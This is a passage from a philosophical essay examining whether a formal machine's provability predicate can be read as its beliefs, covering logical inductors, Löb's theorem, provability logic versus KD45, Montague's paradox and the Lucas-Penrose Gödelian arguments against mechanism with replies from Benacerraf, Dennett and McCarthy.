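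The algorithm finds suitable prices by combining the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day. Every trader has some prices at which it would not trade, and the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the supertrader makes no trades.

These prices do more than forecast what the toy machine will print. The machine can prove neither Gödel's sentence G nor its negation, so shares in either would be worthless if they paid out only on proof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical inductors avoid this. They value shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects the theorems proved so far and the meaning of words such as "not" and "or". Each assignment makes exactly one of G and "not G" true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, and neither has to be zero.

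If such probabilities are degrees of belief, a reasoner can be confident of a theorem long before it has a proof, and can have some confidence in a sentence that has no proof. It can also give a theorem a low probability for a while. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's probabilities become fully consistent only in the limit of infinite time, and they consider the algorithm too inefficient for practical use. The algorithm also does not select what to reason about. It shows that a precise theory of belief without proof is possible, but not that any practical machine has such beliefs.

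A defender of the derivability version could say that an inductor would be certain of exactly the theorems if it could think forever. But most beliefs are less than certain, and even a good reasoner need not believe everything that follows from such beliefs. Suppose an inductor counts as believing any sentence to which it gives a probability above 80%. For each of ten distant digits of π, it is 90% confident that the digit is not a 7. If it treats the digits as independent, it is only about 35% confident that none of the ten is a 7, so it believes each of the ten claims but not their conjunction. This is reasonable, because an inductor that kept pricing such conjunctions above 80 cents would lose money to anyone who sold them to it.

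## Reading a machine's provability predicate as its belief

On the self-report version of the identification, line 191, "Bp", means that the machine believes there is no largest prime. This reading needs its own argument, because someone could count every theorem as a belief and still think B is only a formula about numbers. Finney raised the problem with Marchal in their July 2004 exchange.

### Two uses of the letter B

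Finney was willing to call a machine's theorems its beliefs. He and Marchal could then write "Bq" as their own shorthand for "the machine believes q". But B also appears in the lines the machine prints, and Finney thought it was easy to confuse the two uses. He would say that the machine believes Bp, because Bp is one of its theorems. He hesitated to say that it believes that it believes p, because that would treat the machine's B as a word for belief, and he still didn't know what rules the machine had for using B.

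Marchal replied that he takes a "naive stance" towards the machine. Just as we read its arrow as "if ... then", he reads its B as "believes". He compared the machine to a mathematician who thinks numbers exist independently of us. If we keep reinterpreting her words, we will find it much harder to show her a mistake. If a machine prints Bp and never prints p, Marchal says it has a false belief. He would change his reading if, for example, B turned out to stand for what another machine believes.

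The naive stance resembles Dennett's intentional stance, since both begin by treating the machine as a believer. But Dennett tests the beliefs he attributes by making predictions, whereas Marchal decides to read B as "I believe". He allows that evidence could overturn this reading, so we can check whether it fits how B behaves in the machine's theorems.

Finney asked about rules, but the toy machine needs no special rule for B, because B abbreviates a long formula in the language of arithmetic and the Peano axioms already govern it. Marchal made this point too, but it weakens his comparison of B with the arrow. The arrow has its own logical axioms, which make it behave like "if ... then". B gets its meaning from symbols for operations on numbers, and only the code connects it with sentences.

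Some of the technical claims in the exchange are loose. Finney suggested that "p → q" means "if the machine derives p, it will derive q", which he wrote as Bp → Bq. The two statements are not equivalent, although a machine that has printed "p → q" and uses modus ponens will derive q if it derives p. Let p be Gödel's sentence G and let q be "0 = 1". The machine never derives G, so the statement "if the machine derives G, it will derive 0 = 1" is true. But "if G, then 0 = 1" is false, because G is true. Both men also accepted that B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) is true of the machine but is not one of its theorems, although it is a theorem of Peano arithmetic.

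An accurate machine need not be "normal", though Marchal claimed that any accurate machine obviously is. Smullyan calls a reasoner normal if, whenever he believes p, he also believes that he believes p. A machine that prints only "1 + 1 = 2" is accurate but not normal, because it never prints "B(1 + 1 = 2)". Accuracy guarantees only the converse, that if the machine believes Bp, it believes p. Smullyan calls this stability in *Forever Undecided*.

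### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb formulated three conditions on B, simplifying an earlier set by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. For any sentences A and C:

- Necessitation: if the machine proves A, it proves BA.
- Distribution: the machine proves B(A → C) → (BA → BC).
- Positive introspection: the machine proves BA → BBA.

The toy machine satisfies necessitation because it can check any derivation by calculation. It satisfies distribution because joining a derivation of A to a derivation of A → C and adding C by modus ponens gives a derivation of C, and the machine can prove that this always works. It satisfies positive introspection because it can prove that it obeys necessitation.

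In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that, unlike Gödel's G, is equivalent to the statement that it has a proof is provable. Such a sentence could be provable and therefore true, or unprovable and therefore false. Löb answered the question by showing that if the machine proves BA → A, it proves A. The machine proves this conditional for Henkin's sentence, so it proves the sentence too.

His proof needs a sentence that refers to itself, but the language of arithmetic has no word for "I" or "this". Church explains the trick with an English example. If we put the phrase "when preceded by its quotation is unprovable" after its own quotation, we get a sentence that refers to itself. In arithmetic, a formula's code number replaces the quotation. For any sentence A, we can use this method to construct a sentence L that the machine proves equivalent to BL → A. Roughly, L means "if this sentence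 is provable, then A".

Now suppose that the machine proves BA → A. It can then prove every line in this table:

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (BL → A) | The construction of L |
| 2 | B(L → (BL → A)) | Necessitation, from half of line 1 |
| 3 | BL → B(BL → A) | Distribution, from line 2 |
| 4 | BL → (BBL → BA) | Distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | BL → BBL | Positive introspection |
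| 6 | BL → BA | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | BA → A | Our supposition |
| 8 | BL → A | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | BL | Necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | A | Lines 8 and 10 |

The machine can therefore vouch for a proof of A only if it already has one. Church calls such systems "maximally modest".

Line 10 depends on the distinction between proving BC → C and assuming it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* (2008) illustrates this with a false proof that 2 = 1. In ordinary logic, if assuming H lets us prove F, then H → F is a theorem. Löb's theorem seems to take us from BC → C to C, so (BC → C) → C should be a theorem for every C. It follows that if C has no proof, then C is true. Since 2 = 1 has no proof, it would have to be true. The mistake is to treat BC → C as an assumption. Line 9 would then depend on that assumption, so necessitation, which applies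 only to theorems, could not give line 10. A machine can print Bp whenever it has derived p, yet be unable to prove p → Bp, which would also cover truths it never derives.

### A reasoner who expects a cure

Smullyan restates the theorem for believers. A reasoner of "type 1" believes every logical truth that depends only on words such as "not" and "if", and draws every conclusion he can by modus ponens. A reasoner of "type 4" is also normal, believes that he is normal, and believes that his beliefs obey modus ponens. His beliefs about his beliefs therefore satisfy Löb's three conditions.

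In *Forever Undecided*, such a reasoner visits an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. He is looking for a cure, and he already believes that if he believes the cure will work, it will. Suppose a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the cure will work." He reasons as follows. Suppose I come to believe he is a knight. I will then believe what he said, and I will also believe that I believe he is a knight. I will therefore believe the cure will work, and so it will. This means that what he said is true and he is a knight. I now believe he is a knight, so the cure will work.

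The reasoner has learned nothing about medicine. The native's remark plays the role of L, and the reasoner follows the same steps as in the table. A type 4 reasoner who can form sentences like L doesn't need the native's remark, so he comes to believe p whenever he believes "if I believe p, then p is true".

People seem able to believe such a conditional and remain undecided. A woman who forms opinions about her fridge only by looking inside can think, before she opens it, "If I come to believe that there is milk in there, there will be," without concluding that there is milk. If a native offered her Smullyan's argument with milk in place of the cure, she could answer that the argument lets her reach the belief without looking. Unlike the toy machine, she can give up the conditional instead of accepting the conclusion, and she should, because she trusted the belief on the assumption that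 she would form it by looking.

Smullyan also describes a "conceited" reasoner, who believes, for every proposition p, that if he believes p, then p is true. A native tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The reasoner thinks that if the native were a knave, the statement would be false, so he would come to believe that the native is a knight. Since he trusts all his beliefs, he infers that the native would then be a knight after all. He therefore concludes that the native is a knight, which makes the native's statement false. His belief in his own accuracy leads him into an error that a more modest reasoner would have avoided.

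### Provability logic and the usual logic of belief

The logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, consists of the ordinary logic of "not" and "if", necessitation, distribution and the axiom B(Bp → p) → Bp. Positive introspection follows from these. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Provability Logic* explains, Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is complete for Peano arithmetic. If a formula is not in GL, we can replace its letters with arithmetical sentences so that Peano arithmetic does not prove the result. So if GL lacks some principle about belief, the toy machine lacks it too.

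*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) describes another logic, KD45, as perhaps the dominant formal account of belief. The table compares the two logics. In KD45, "0 = 1" stands for any contradiction.

| Principle | What it means if B is belief | GL | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | Beliefs obey modus ponens | Yes | Yes |
| From p, infer Bp | The believer believes every theorem of the logic | Yes | Yes |
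| Bp → BBp | If she believes p, she believes that she does | Yes | Yes |
| ¬B(0 = 1) | She believes no contradiction | No | Yes |
| ¬Bp → B¬Bp | If she does not believe p, she believes that she does not | No | Yes |
| B(Bp → p) | She believes that if she believes p, p is true | No | Yes |
| B(Bp → p) → Bp | If she believes that, she believes p | Yes | No |
| Bp → p | Her beliefs are true | No | No |

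Neither logic requires beliefs to be true, so in this respect provability is like belief and unlike knowledge. The logics differ on how far a believer can trust and survey her own beliefs.

In KD45, B(Bp → p) follows from the introspection principles. If an agent believes p, she believes any conditional that ends in p, including Bp → p. If she does not believe p, she believes that she does not, so she believes the "if" part is false and therefore believes the conditional. If we added Löb's axiom to KD45, she would therefore believe every sentence, including "0 = 1", which would violate the rule that she believes no contradiction.

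In Hintikka's possible-worlds picture, KD45 requires that at least one world always fits the believer's beliefs. In GL, if we start from any world and keep moving to a world that fits the machine's beliefs at the current one, we eventually reach a world where no world fits its beliefs, so the machine believes everything there, including contradictions. If the machine is consistent at the starting world, positive introspection guarantees that this last world also fits its beliefs at the starting world, so it cannot rule out that it is inconsistent.

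Suppose we try to repair the toy machine by adding "not B(0 = 1)" to its axioms, with B now covering derivations from the enlarged list. The machine can derive B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 from this axiom, since a conditional with a false "if" part is true. Löb's theorem then implies that it can derive "0 = 1", which contradicts its theorem that 0 is not 1. Ahrenbach calls this the "Consistency Disaster".

If B still covers only the old axioms, however, the new axiom is true, and the enlarged machine correctly proves that the old one is consistent. It still cannot prove its own consistency. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes the resulting problem for agents that must trust one another's reasoning or their own future reasoning.

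Adding negative introspection, ¬Bp → B¬Bp, causes a subtler problem. When p is "0 = 1", negative introspection gives ¬B(0 = 1) → B¬B(0 = 1), and Löb's axiom gives B¬B(0 = 1) → B(0 = 1). Together they give ¬B(0 = 1) → B(0 = 1). A sentence that follows from its own negation is a theorem, so the machine proves B(0 = 1), which means it proves its own inconsistency. If the machine is consistent, this theorem is false, as it is for the altered machine with the extra axiom "B(0 = 1)".

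Finney had proposed the axiom p → Bp as a way to make a machine normal, but suspected that it was too strong. The axiom has the same effect, because replacing p with "not B(0 = 1)" gives the conditional we have just used. Marchal replied that the axiom would also make the machine complete. If every instance of the axiom were true, the machine would indeed prove every truth in its language. But by Gödel's first theorem, no consistent machine that can prove the basic facts of arithmetic proves every such truth, so for these machines some instances must be false.

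### Not believing in Santa Claus

In September 2004 a correspondent called Jacques made the point about negative introspection to Marchal without formulas. He wrote that if he doesn't believe that Santa Claus exists, then he believes that he doesn't believe it. He suggested saying that the machine is "sure" of p rather than that it "believes" p. Marchal didn't discuss the Santa Claus example, but answered that Gödel's second theorem rules out "sure".

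In English, "I don't believe in Santa Claus" usually means that the speaker thinks there is no Santa Claus. In arithmetic, let "0 = 1" take the place of "Santa Claus exists". The toy machine proves that 0 is not 1, and by necessitation it also prints "B(not 0 = 1)", which on the self-report version reports that it believes 0 is not 1. But it never prints "not B(0 = 1)", which would report that it does not believe 0 = 1. People move from the first report to the second without noticing, because they assume they don't believe both a sentence and its negation. The toy machine would need to prove its own consistency to make the same inference.

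The limitation extends to every sentence. An inconsistent machine proves everything, so a machine that fails to prove even one sentence is consistent. The toy machine can prove this implication. If it proved "not Bp" for any p, it could therefore also prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem. So no line of the printout ever has the form "not Bp". On the self-report version, the machine lacks infinitely many beliefs but never believes that it lacks any particular one.

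KD45 errs in the opposite direction by requiring that anyone who lacks a belief also believes that she lacks it. Someone who has never heard of a village has no belief about its population, and she probably has no belief that she lacks one. Ahrenbach calls the corresponding axiom for knowledge "clearly invalid for humans". But people can recognise many of their missing beliefs, and often they need to. A doctor who does not yet believe that a patient has pneumonia orders a scan because she knows that she hasn't made up her mind.

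### The conflation objection

We can now state Finney's worry as an argument that the self-report version confuses two notions:

1. If the machine's B means "I believe", the machine should reason with B roughly as a rational believer reasons about her own beliefs.
2. A rational believer can sometimes recognise that she does not believe something.
3. She can also sometimes accept "if I come to believe p, p is true" while she is undecided about p.
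4. The toy machine can never do either of these things.
5. So its B does not mean "I believe".

The claim about the toy machine is a theorem, and the examples of the doctor and the woman with the fridge support the claims about rational believers. A defender might therefore deny that the meaning of B depends on how the machine reasons with it. On the derivability version, B holds of exactly the sentences the machine believes, and perhaps that is enough for B to mean belief.

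Other formulas also hold of exactly the theorems, so this property isn't enough to justify reading B as the machine's belief. Smullyan describes reasoners who remember the order in which they acquired their beliefs. He modelled them on a method J. Barkley Rosser used to strengthen Gödel's first theorem. Using Rosser's idea, we can define Rp as "p has a derivation with a lower code number than any derivation of not p". Since the toy machine is consistent, no theorem's negation has a derivation, so R holds of exactly the theorems, just as B does.

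But the machine can prove "not R(0 = 1)". It has a derivation of "not 0 = 1" with some code number n, and it can check that no number below n codes a derivation of "0 = 1". If R means "I believe", the machine believes that it does not believe 0 = 1, as Jacques would expect. However, by Löb's argument, R must violate distribution or positive introspection. We cannot determine from a list of the machine's theorems whether B or R is its word for belief. We would have to consider how the machine reasons with each formula, and it does not reason with either quite as people reason about their beliefs.

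Marchal could answer that people are the wrong standard. When Tenneson (2012) asked him in *questions on machines, belief, awareness, and knowledge* what properties B has, Marchal answered that B can play the role of belief for "ideally correct machines" because Bp → p is not a theorem. In his reply to Jacques, he also associated science with belief that others can check, never with certainty. On this view, the machine does not assert its own consistency, which is the proper attitude for a believer who might be wrong.

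This is partly right. Smullyan defines his reasoners by what they believe, without mentioning axioms or derivations. Löb's theorem therefore applies to any believer who satisfies the three conditions and can form sentences like L, even if she arrives at her beliefs by looking or guessing. No such believer can also obey KD45, so a critic who wants to allow self-reference cannot hold B to KD45 as the standard for belief.

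But the machine's limitation is unlike a scientist's modesty. A scientist who worries about mistakes usually trusts some of her methods more than others, and can say why. The toy machine can't prove Bp → p for any sentence p that it can't prove, and this would be true even if nobody could reasonably doubt its axioms. The absence of Bp → p also doesn't show that B is belief, since "it is possible that p" doesn't imply p either.

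### Weaker axioms and Montague's paradox

Ahrenbach thinks we should change the logic of belief so that a believer can reason about self-referential sentences without contradiction. He rejects giving up the rule against contradictory beliefs, because the logic would then only describe how people think, not set a standard for thinking correctly. Instead he drops positive and negative introspection for belief. Line 5 of Löb's proof then fails, but the logic also allows someone to believe p without believing that she does.

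He adds a knowledge operator K, with Kp → p, and a principle he calls Reasonable Belief, under which someone believes p only if she does not believe that she does not know p. This rules out believing "it is raining, but I don't know that it is".

Keeping KD45 and excluding self-referential sentences avoids the problem. Ahrenbach replies that people understand such sentences, so a logic for people should include them. He also points out that these logics often include common knowledge, which logicians define with the self-referential sentence "p, and everybody knows this sentence". That argument is weaker, because logicians combine common knowledge with the usual logic of knowledge without contradiction. Löb's sentence L is more troublesome because it occurs in the "if" part of its own definition.

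Ahrenbach's logic avoids Löb's theorem, but a different argument refutes its account of knowledge. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that we get a contradiction if K is a predicate of sentences, Kp → p holds for every p, and necessitation holds for K. We can construct a sentence k equivalent to "not Kk" by the method that gave us L. If Kk, then k is true, and so not Kk. Hence not Kk. Since k is equivalent to "not Kk", we have also proved k, and necessitation then gives Kk, which is a contradiction. Ahrenbach keeps both Kp → p and necessitation, so his logic is inconsistent once it contains the self-referential sentences that he wants to allow. His belief operator has no principle like Kp → p, so Montague's argument does not affect it.

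Montague's argument requires K to be a predicate, which applies to names of sentences as "is long" does. In KD45, B is usually a modal operator, which attaches directly to a sentence. The language has no names for sentences, so nobody can construct k in it. But a predicate is useful to a believer. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, mentions a reasoner's thought that it has a false belief. To express this without identifying the belief, the reasoner has to generalise over sentences. The toy machine's B is also a predicate, and the machine avoids Montague's contradiction only because Bp → p is not always a theorem.

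### Adding truth

Marchal also has a notion that includes truth. He told Jacques he would define being sure of p as "Bp and p", an idea he traces to Plato's *Theaetetus*. Smullyan uses the same definition for "correctly believes". The machine can trivially prove that if Bp and p, then p. Since Peano arithmetic is sound, Bp and "Bp and p" are both true of exactly the theorems, but the machine cannot prove that they always agree. Marchal notes in the 2012 thread that Bp obeys the logic GL, which he calls G, while "Bp and p" obeys a different logic, S4Grz.

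This definition handles part of the Santa Claus problem. The machine can prove that it does not know 0 = 1, because 0 is not 1. But negative introspection still fails. B(0 = 1) is false, so the machine does not know it, but the machine cannot prove that it lacks this knowledge, because such a proof would again give it a proof of its own consistency.

The definition also satisfies Kp → p and necessitation, but it avoids Montague's contradiction because no formula of arithmetic means "x is the number of a provable and true sentence". We can write "Bp and p" for each sentence p separately, but constructing k requires a predicate. Marchal expresses this by saying that the self given by "Bp and p" has no name. Smullyan makes a related point about the island in *Forever Undecided*. If a type 1 reasoner believes the rules, and the rules hold, no native can tell him, "You will never correctly believe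 that I am a knight." The reasoner would correctly believe that the native is a knight, which would make the native's statement false and the native a knave as well.

"Bp and p" is a reasonable definition of knowledge for a machine whose only grounds are proofs. It is a strange definition of being sure, since whether someone is sure of something does not normally depend on whether it is true. It also does not support the self-report version, because it defines knowledge in terms of B, and we would still need a reason to think that B is belief.

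Gödel noticed in 1933 that "provable" has two meanings with different logics. He was interpreting intuitionistic logic, in which asserting a statement means claiming a proof of it, and his axioms for "provable" included Bp → p. He remarked that they do not hold for provability in a fixed formal system that contains arithmetic, because the system would then prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and therefore its own consistency. His axioms fit informal provability, which is what mathematicians usually mean when they say they can prove something. Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, defines a hypothesis as provable in this sense if someone could in principle come to know it by a normal mathematical process.

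A mathematician who accepts an informal proof of p normally believes p, which may be part of why it seems natural to read the toy machine's B as belief. But B covers only derivations from one list of axioms. A mathematician may reasonably count Smullyan's argument for the consistency of Peano arithmetic as a proof, but it is not one of those derivations.

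## The identification in Gödelian arguments against mechanism

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued against mechanism, the view that we can explain minds as machines. He argued from Gödel's first theorem that no machine can do everything a mind can. Much of the later debate is about whether people are consistent and could know that they are. But his argument also depends on a claim about machines, which is a form of the identification.

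### What a machine can produce as true

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas argues roughly as follows:

1. The sentences that a machine can produce as true are exactly the theorems of some formal system. **(This premise needs the identification.)**
2. If a formal system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, its Gödel sentence is true but the system does not prove it.
3. So a consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic cannot produce the Gödel sentence of its system as true.
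4. A mind can see that this sentence is true.
5. So no such machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas compares what the machine produces as true with what a mind sees to be true, so producing a sentence as true has to be the machine's counterpart of accepting it. He doesn't say, however, that the machine "believes" its theorems.

He defends premise 1 by describing how we could keep a record of a machine's run. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. If we write each situation as a formula and each operation as a rule that leads from one formula to another, the record is a formal proof. The machine may choose at random between permitted operations, such as adding one number or another to both sides of an equation, because a formal system specifies only what one may derive.

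Lucas asks what a machine could do with unlimited time and without wearing out, so premise 1 belongs to the derivability version. The output version would not help him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Boyer objected in 1983 that any person's output is finite, so a programmer could put all of it into a machine. Lucas answered that he was asking what a living person can do, rather than what she ends up doing.

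Part of premise 1 is beyond dispute. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that follows a finite list of instructions for reading and writing symbols. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, points out that everyone in the debate accepts that a formal system proves the same sentences that the corresponding Turing machine produces, and that this is a basic theorem. But Lucas needs a claim about producing sentences as true, and the theorem is only about producing them.

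His record of a machine's run does not supply that claim. We could record a chess computer's run in the same way, with positions as formulas and moves as rules, but the last line would be a position, which no one can assert. The record of a machine that reasons from suppositions would also include sentences it was only supposing. Someone has to decide which lines count as the machine's claims before we can ask whether they are theorems.

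The formal system may also look nothing like reasoning. The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument, and in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* he claimed that if a formal system captured our reasoning, we could see that its axioms were true and its rules valid. Chalmers (1995) replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the system might simulate a whole brain, taking in a sentence and eventually answering "yes" or "no". We can find axioms and rules that yield the accepted sentences and their consequences, but a single rule might be about as complicated as the whole simulation. Calling these sentences theorems means only that a mechanical procedure generates them, not that the machine has reasons for them that anyone could check.

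### Two meanings of "prove"

Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, objected that Lucas's argument depends on a shift in the meaning of "prove". He called the machine Maud. Gödel's theorem shows that Maud, if consistent, cannot derive its Gödel sentence from its own axioms by its own rules, but Lucas cannot derive the sentence that way either. He can perhaps argue informally that it is true, and Benacerraf saw nothing in Gödel's theorems to stop Maud from becoming convinced by the same argument, provided that it did not count the argument as one of its formal proofs. If a machine can't be convinced of anything, then mechanism is false for a reason unrelated to Gödel.

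Benacerraf then looked for a single sense of "prove" that would make the argument work. Suppose that proving a sentence means deriving it in some consistent system that includes arithmetic. Lucas can add Maud's Gödel sentence to Maud's axioms and derive it in one line. But Maud can also prove that the sentence is a theorem of the enlarged system, so this does not distinguish Lucas from Maud. Lucas would also have to claim that he has proved the new axiom, in a sense that does not mean derivability in a particular system. The argument then uses one sense throughout, but Benacerraf found very little reason to believe that Lucas could prove every machine's Gödel sentence in that sense.

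In *Satan stultified* (1968), Lucas replied that he had taken care not to use "prove" in this way. He had contrasted what is provable in the machine's system with what he could produce as true. He also didn't think that informal arguments would help Maud. A programmer could make Maud print formal proofs and also go through steps that resemble a woman convincing herself of something. Both would follow from the program, so some formal system would cover both, though not necessarily the one Maud uses for its proofs. Lucas thought that a mechanist had to say the same about people. He therefore treated premise 1 as his opponent's commitment, while he himself denied that truth is provability in any given system.

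Lucas is right that if a program generates Maud's informal convictions, we can list them mechanically along with its formal theorems. But his reply changes which system we are discussing. Suppose Maud's formal theorems are those of Peano arithmetic, and it is also informally convinced of Gödel's sentence G. The combined system proves G, so the sentence it cannot prove is a different one. We have also lost our reason for thinking the system consistent, because it now includes any mistakes Maud makes in its informal arguments. Counting every conviction as a theorem makes the identification true by definition, but being a theorem no longer gives us any reason to think a sentence is true.

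### One device under several descriptions

In "The Abilities of Men and Machines", a chapter of *Brainstorms*, Dennett argues that a physical machine is not a theorem-prover in itself. Gödel's theorem applies to Turing machines, which are abstract. A physical device counts as a particular Turing machine only under a description that specifies which of its features are symbols, which changes are steps in the computation and which are breakdowns.

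Dennett imagines two people who come across a machine that reads paper tape. One decides that it extracts square roots in binary arithmetic. He finds that its program gives good answers up to 100 but sometimes fails for larger numbers, and that its tape reader often misreads the holes when someone tips the machine on its side. The other decides that it detects symmetries in the pattern of holes and reports them in English, in a variation on Morse code. She counts tipping the machine as new input, to which it responds correctly, and thinks its only defect is a straight cog that should be bent. They make the same predictions about how every part will move, but disagree about what the machine is computing and when it has gone wrong.

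According to Dennett, asking a machine's designer would settle what the designer had in mind, but not what the machine is. If someone else buys the machine and uses it to classify symmetries, then on his view it is a symmetry classifier. Even two people who agree about which marks are symbols and how the machine transforms them can interpret the output differently, one as the prime factors of numbers and the other as proofs of theorems. So whether a device proves one system's theorems, another's or none depends partly on how we choose to describe it. Dennett even suggests that a clever enough mathematician could interpret a baby's babbling and arm-waving as proofs in non-Euclidean geometry.

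McCarthy thought this last suggestion incredibly improbable, for the reason he gave about cryptograms. He was probably right about the baby, but Dennett's argument doesn't need such an extreme case. A person can fit two descriptions at once without strained interpretation. Dennett imagines a mathematician called Brown sitting next to a computer and writing out the same theorems in the same order. While Brown follows the computer's program, he can't prove its Gödel sentence. But if we ask him to stop and write a few symbols out of order, he can do it immediately, so he was always more than that theorem-prover.

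A computer can change roles too. In a postscript, Dennett imagines a program, WUNDERKIND, that learns to simulate a simple Turing machine by hand from the same instruction book schoolchildren use. It cannot produce the simple machine's Gödel sentence as part of the simulation. Between exercises, however, it asks questions and says true and false things in English, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent it from offering a proof of that sentence then. Dennett says the theorem also does not prevent it from offering proofs of the Gödel sentences of its own program and of the computer that runs it.

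Lucas could answer that the program also governs the conversation. Suppose we collect all the arithmetical sentences that WUNDERKIND would ever assert in English. If they are consistent with Peano arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence for this collection together with the Peano axioms, and WUNDERKIND never asserts it. This is a real limit, but we had to decide which of the computer's outputs were assertions before we could find it. Lucas cannot use premise 1 to make that decision, because the premise already assumes that we know what the machine produces as true.

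### McCarthy's dialogue

McCarthy agreed with Dennett that Gödel's theorem does not show that people can do things machines can't, but he disagreed about the reasons. In *Comments on Dennett's The Abilities of Men and Machines* (1979), he pointed out that theories of arithmetic have Gödel sentences, but Turing machines in general do not. For any such theory, we can build a machine that lists its theorems, and if the theory is consistent, the machine will never list the theory's Gödel sentence, G. But we can also program one machine to list the theorems of every such theory, labelling each theorem with its theory. That machine would print G, labelled with a theory that has G as an axiom, and "not G" with another label, but it would be odd to conclude that it believed both.

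A program can use a theory in other ways than listing its theorems. McCarthy mentions one that works out the consequences of any theory we describe to it, but uses a preferred theory to answer questions about arithmetic when we specify no other. He imagines a conversation between such a machine and Jones, whose abilities are supposed to exceed any machine's.

Jones asks for the machine's theory of arithmetic, and the machine prints the axioms it normally uses. Jones triumphantly produces a true sentence that the machine will never prove. The machine recognises a Gödel sentence for those axioms and asks why Jones thinks it is true. He says it is true if the machine's arithmetic is consistent. The machine agrees, adds that the converse also holds, and says it was hoping for some further reason to believe its arithmetic is consistent. Jones promises to think about it. When the machine offers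 to play the same game with his theory of arithmetic, he says he is not committed to any specific one.

McCarthy's main complaint is that Dennett leaves the consistency condition out of his summary of the argument against mechanism, although he mentions it later. The omission makes Jones seem to know something that the machine does not. Jones and the machine both accept the conditional "if these axioms are consistent, the Gödel sentence is true", and Jones has no better grounds than the machine for believing that the axioms are consistent. McCarthy goes further and claims that no human knows that even Peano arithmetic is consistent. Smullyan would have disagreed, but Jones could not rely on Smullyan's argument for a system complicated enough to model a person.

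Lucas had another way to get the missing premise. If a mechanist says that a system is equivalent to Lucas, he must grant that the system is consistent, because Lucas is. Jones cannot argue this way, because his opponent has said only that it uses its axioms, not that they are equivalent to Jones.

The derivability version gives a poor account of this machine. If the machine believed exactly what follows from its preferred axioms, it would have no opinion about whether Jones has given it a good reason, because no sentence of arithmetic expresses that. It also treats the axioms as open to discussion and wants more support for them. Jones says he is not committed to one theory, and the machine could say the same, since it began by offering to consider any theory he liked. Lucas would insist that some larger system generates every line the machine could print in any conversation. But those lines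 would include questions and jokes, so they would not be a list of the machine's beliefs.

Someone who accepts Peano arithmetic usually also accepts that it is consistent. McCarthy notes that adding this as an axiom gives a new theory, whose consistency we can then add as another axiom. We can continue beyond any finite number of steps, but according to work by Solomon Feferman, which McCarthy describes from memory, no single rule fixes in advance how to continue. McCarthy concludes that Peano arithmetic lacks only consistency axioms like these, but that it lacks infinitely many of them. If a believer strengthens its theory in this way, its theorems at any one stage do not include everything it would accept on reflection.

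McCarthy also rejected Dennett's claim that logic restricts only our descriptions of things, because he thought it restricted what machines can do. Suppose an object could quickly determine whether any given program would eventually stop. We could use it to break any cipher whose key was shorter than the message, by checking whether some possible message consisted almost entirely of English words, then whether there was one whose first bit was zero, and so on. Turing proved that no program can answer such questions about every program, so nobody will read secret messages by running this procedure on an ordinary computer, however they describe the computer's states. McCarthy was unsure whether Dennett would accept this as a counterexample. The example does show that some limits on machines have effects we can observe without attributing any beliefs. But we still need the identification to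 turn a limit on what a machine prints into a limit on what it believes.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing had replied to arguments of this kind in 1950 by pointing out, as Lucas reports, that every person gets some questions wrong, as every machine does. This suggests a distinction that premise 1 obscures, between a program running without a fault and the machine that runs it having only true beliefs. WUNDERKIND might tell its teacher that 91 is prime, as a child might, because it followed every instruction correctly. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, so if WUNDERKIND's assertions also contradict one another, the theorem does not rule out its asserting any particular sentence.

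Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are like a machine's occasional malfunctions, because people withdraw inconsistent claims when they notice the inconsistency. A machine that was really inconsistent, he thought, would keep affirming both halves of a contradiction and would affirm any other sentence too. But WUNDERKIND's program produces the mistake about 91 when it runs properly, so the mistake is not a malfunction. And an inconsistent machine with rules as weak as those of Konolige's believers would not assert every sentence.

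The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that sometimes adds an unproved sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, to its axioms and drops it if it leads to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine would still follow definite rules for adding and dropping axioms, so Gödel's method would apply to those rules too.

This reply is too quick, as a simple example shows. Each day a machine adds one more computer program to a list and runs every program on the list for one more step. It believes of each program that it will never stop, and gives up the belief if the program stops. Taken together, all the beliefs the machine ever holds conflict with simple arithmetic, which can prove of any program that stops that it does. The beliefs it never gives up are exactly the truths of the form "this program never stops", and no formal system has exactly those theorems. If one did, we could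 find out whether any given program stops by running it while searching through the system's theorems, which would contradict Turing's result. One of the lasting beliefs is that a program searching for a derivation of G from the Peano axioms will never stop, which amounts to G itself.

Premise 1 is therefore false of this machine's lasting beliefs, although the machine is entirely mechanical. Lucas could fairly say that it is a poor model of a mathematician, because it has no reason for its beliefs when it adopts them and cannot tell which will last. But he based premise 1 on the fact that machines follow definite rules, and this machine follows such rules.

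### Believing in one's own consistency

Lucas thought it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency, and counted this as another difference between minds and machines. Penrose used a similar assumption in a second argument, which Chalmers considered much better than the usual Gödelian ones. Suppose I know that I am the formal system F. I know that I am sound, so I infer that F is sound. I also infer that F would still be sound if we added the statement that I am F, so I accept the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system. But with my new knowledge I am in effect that enlarged system, which cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded that I cannot be F, or at least cannot know that I am.

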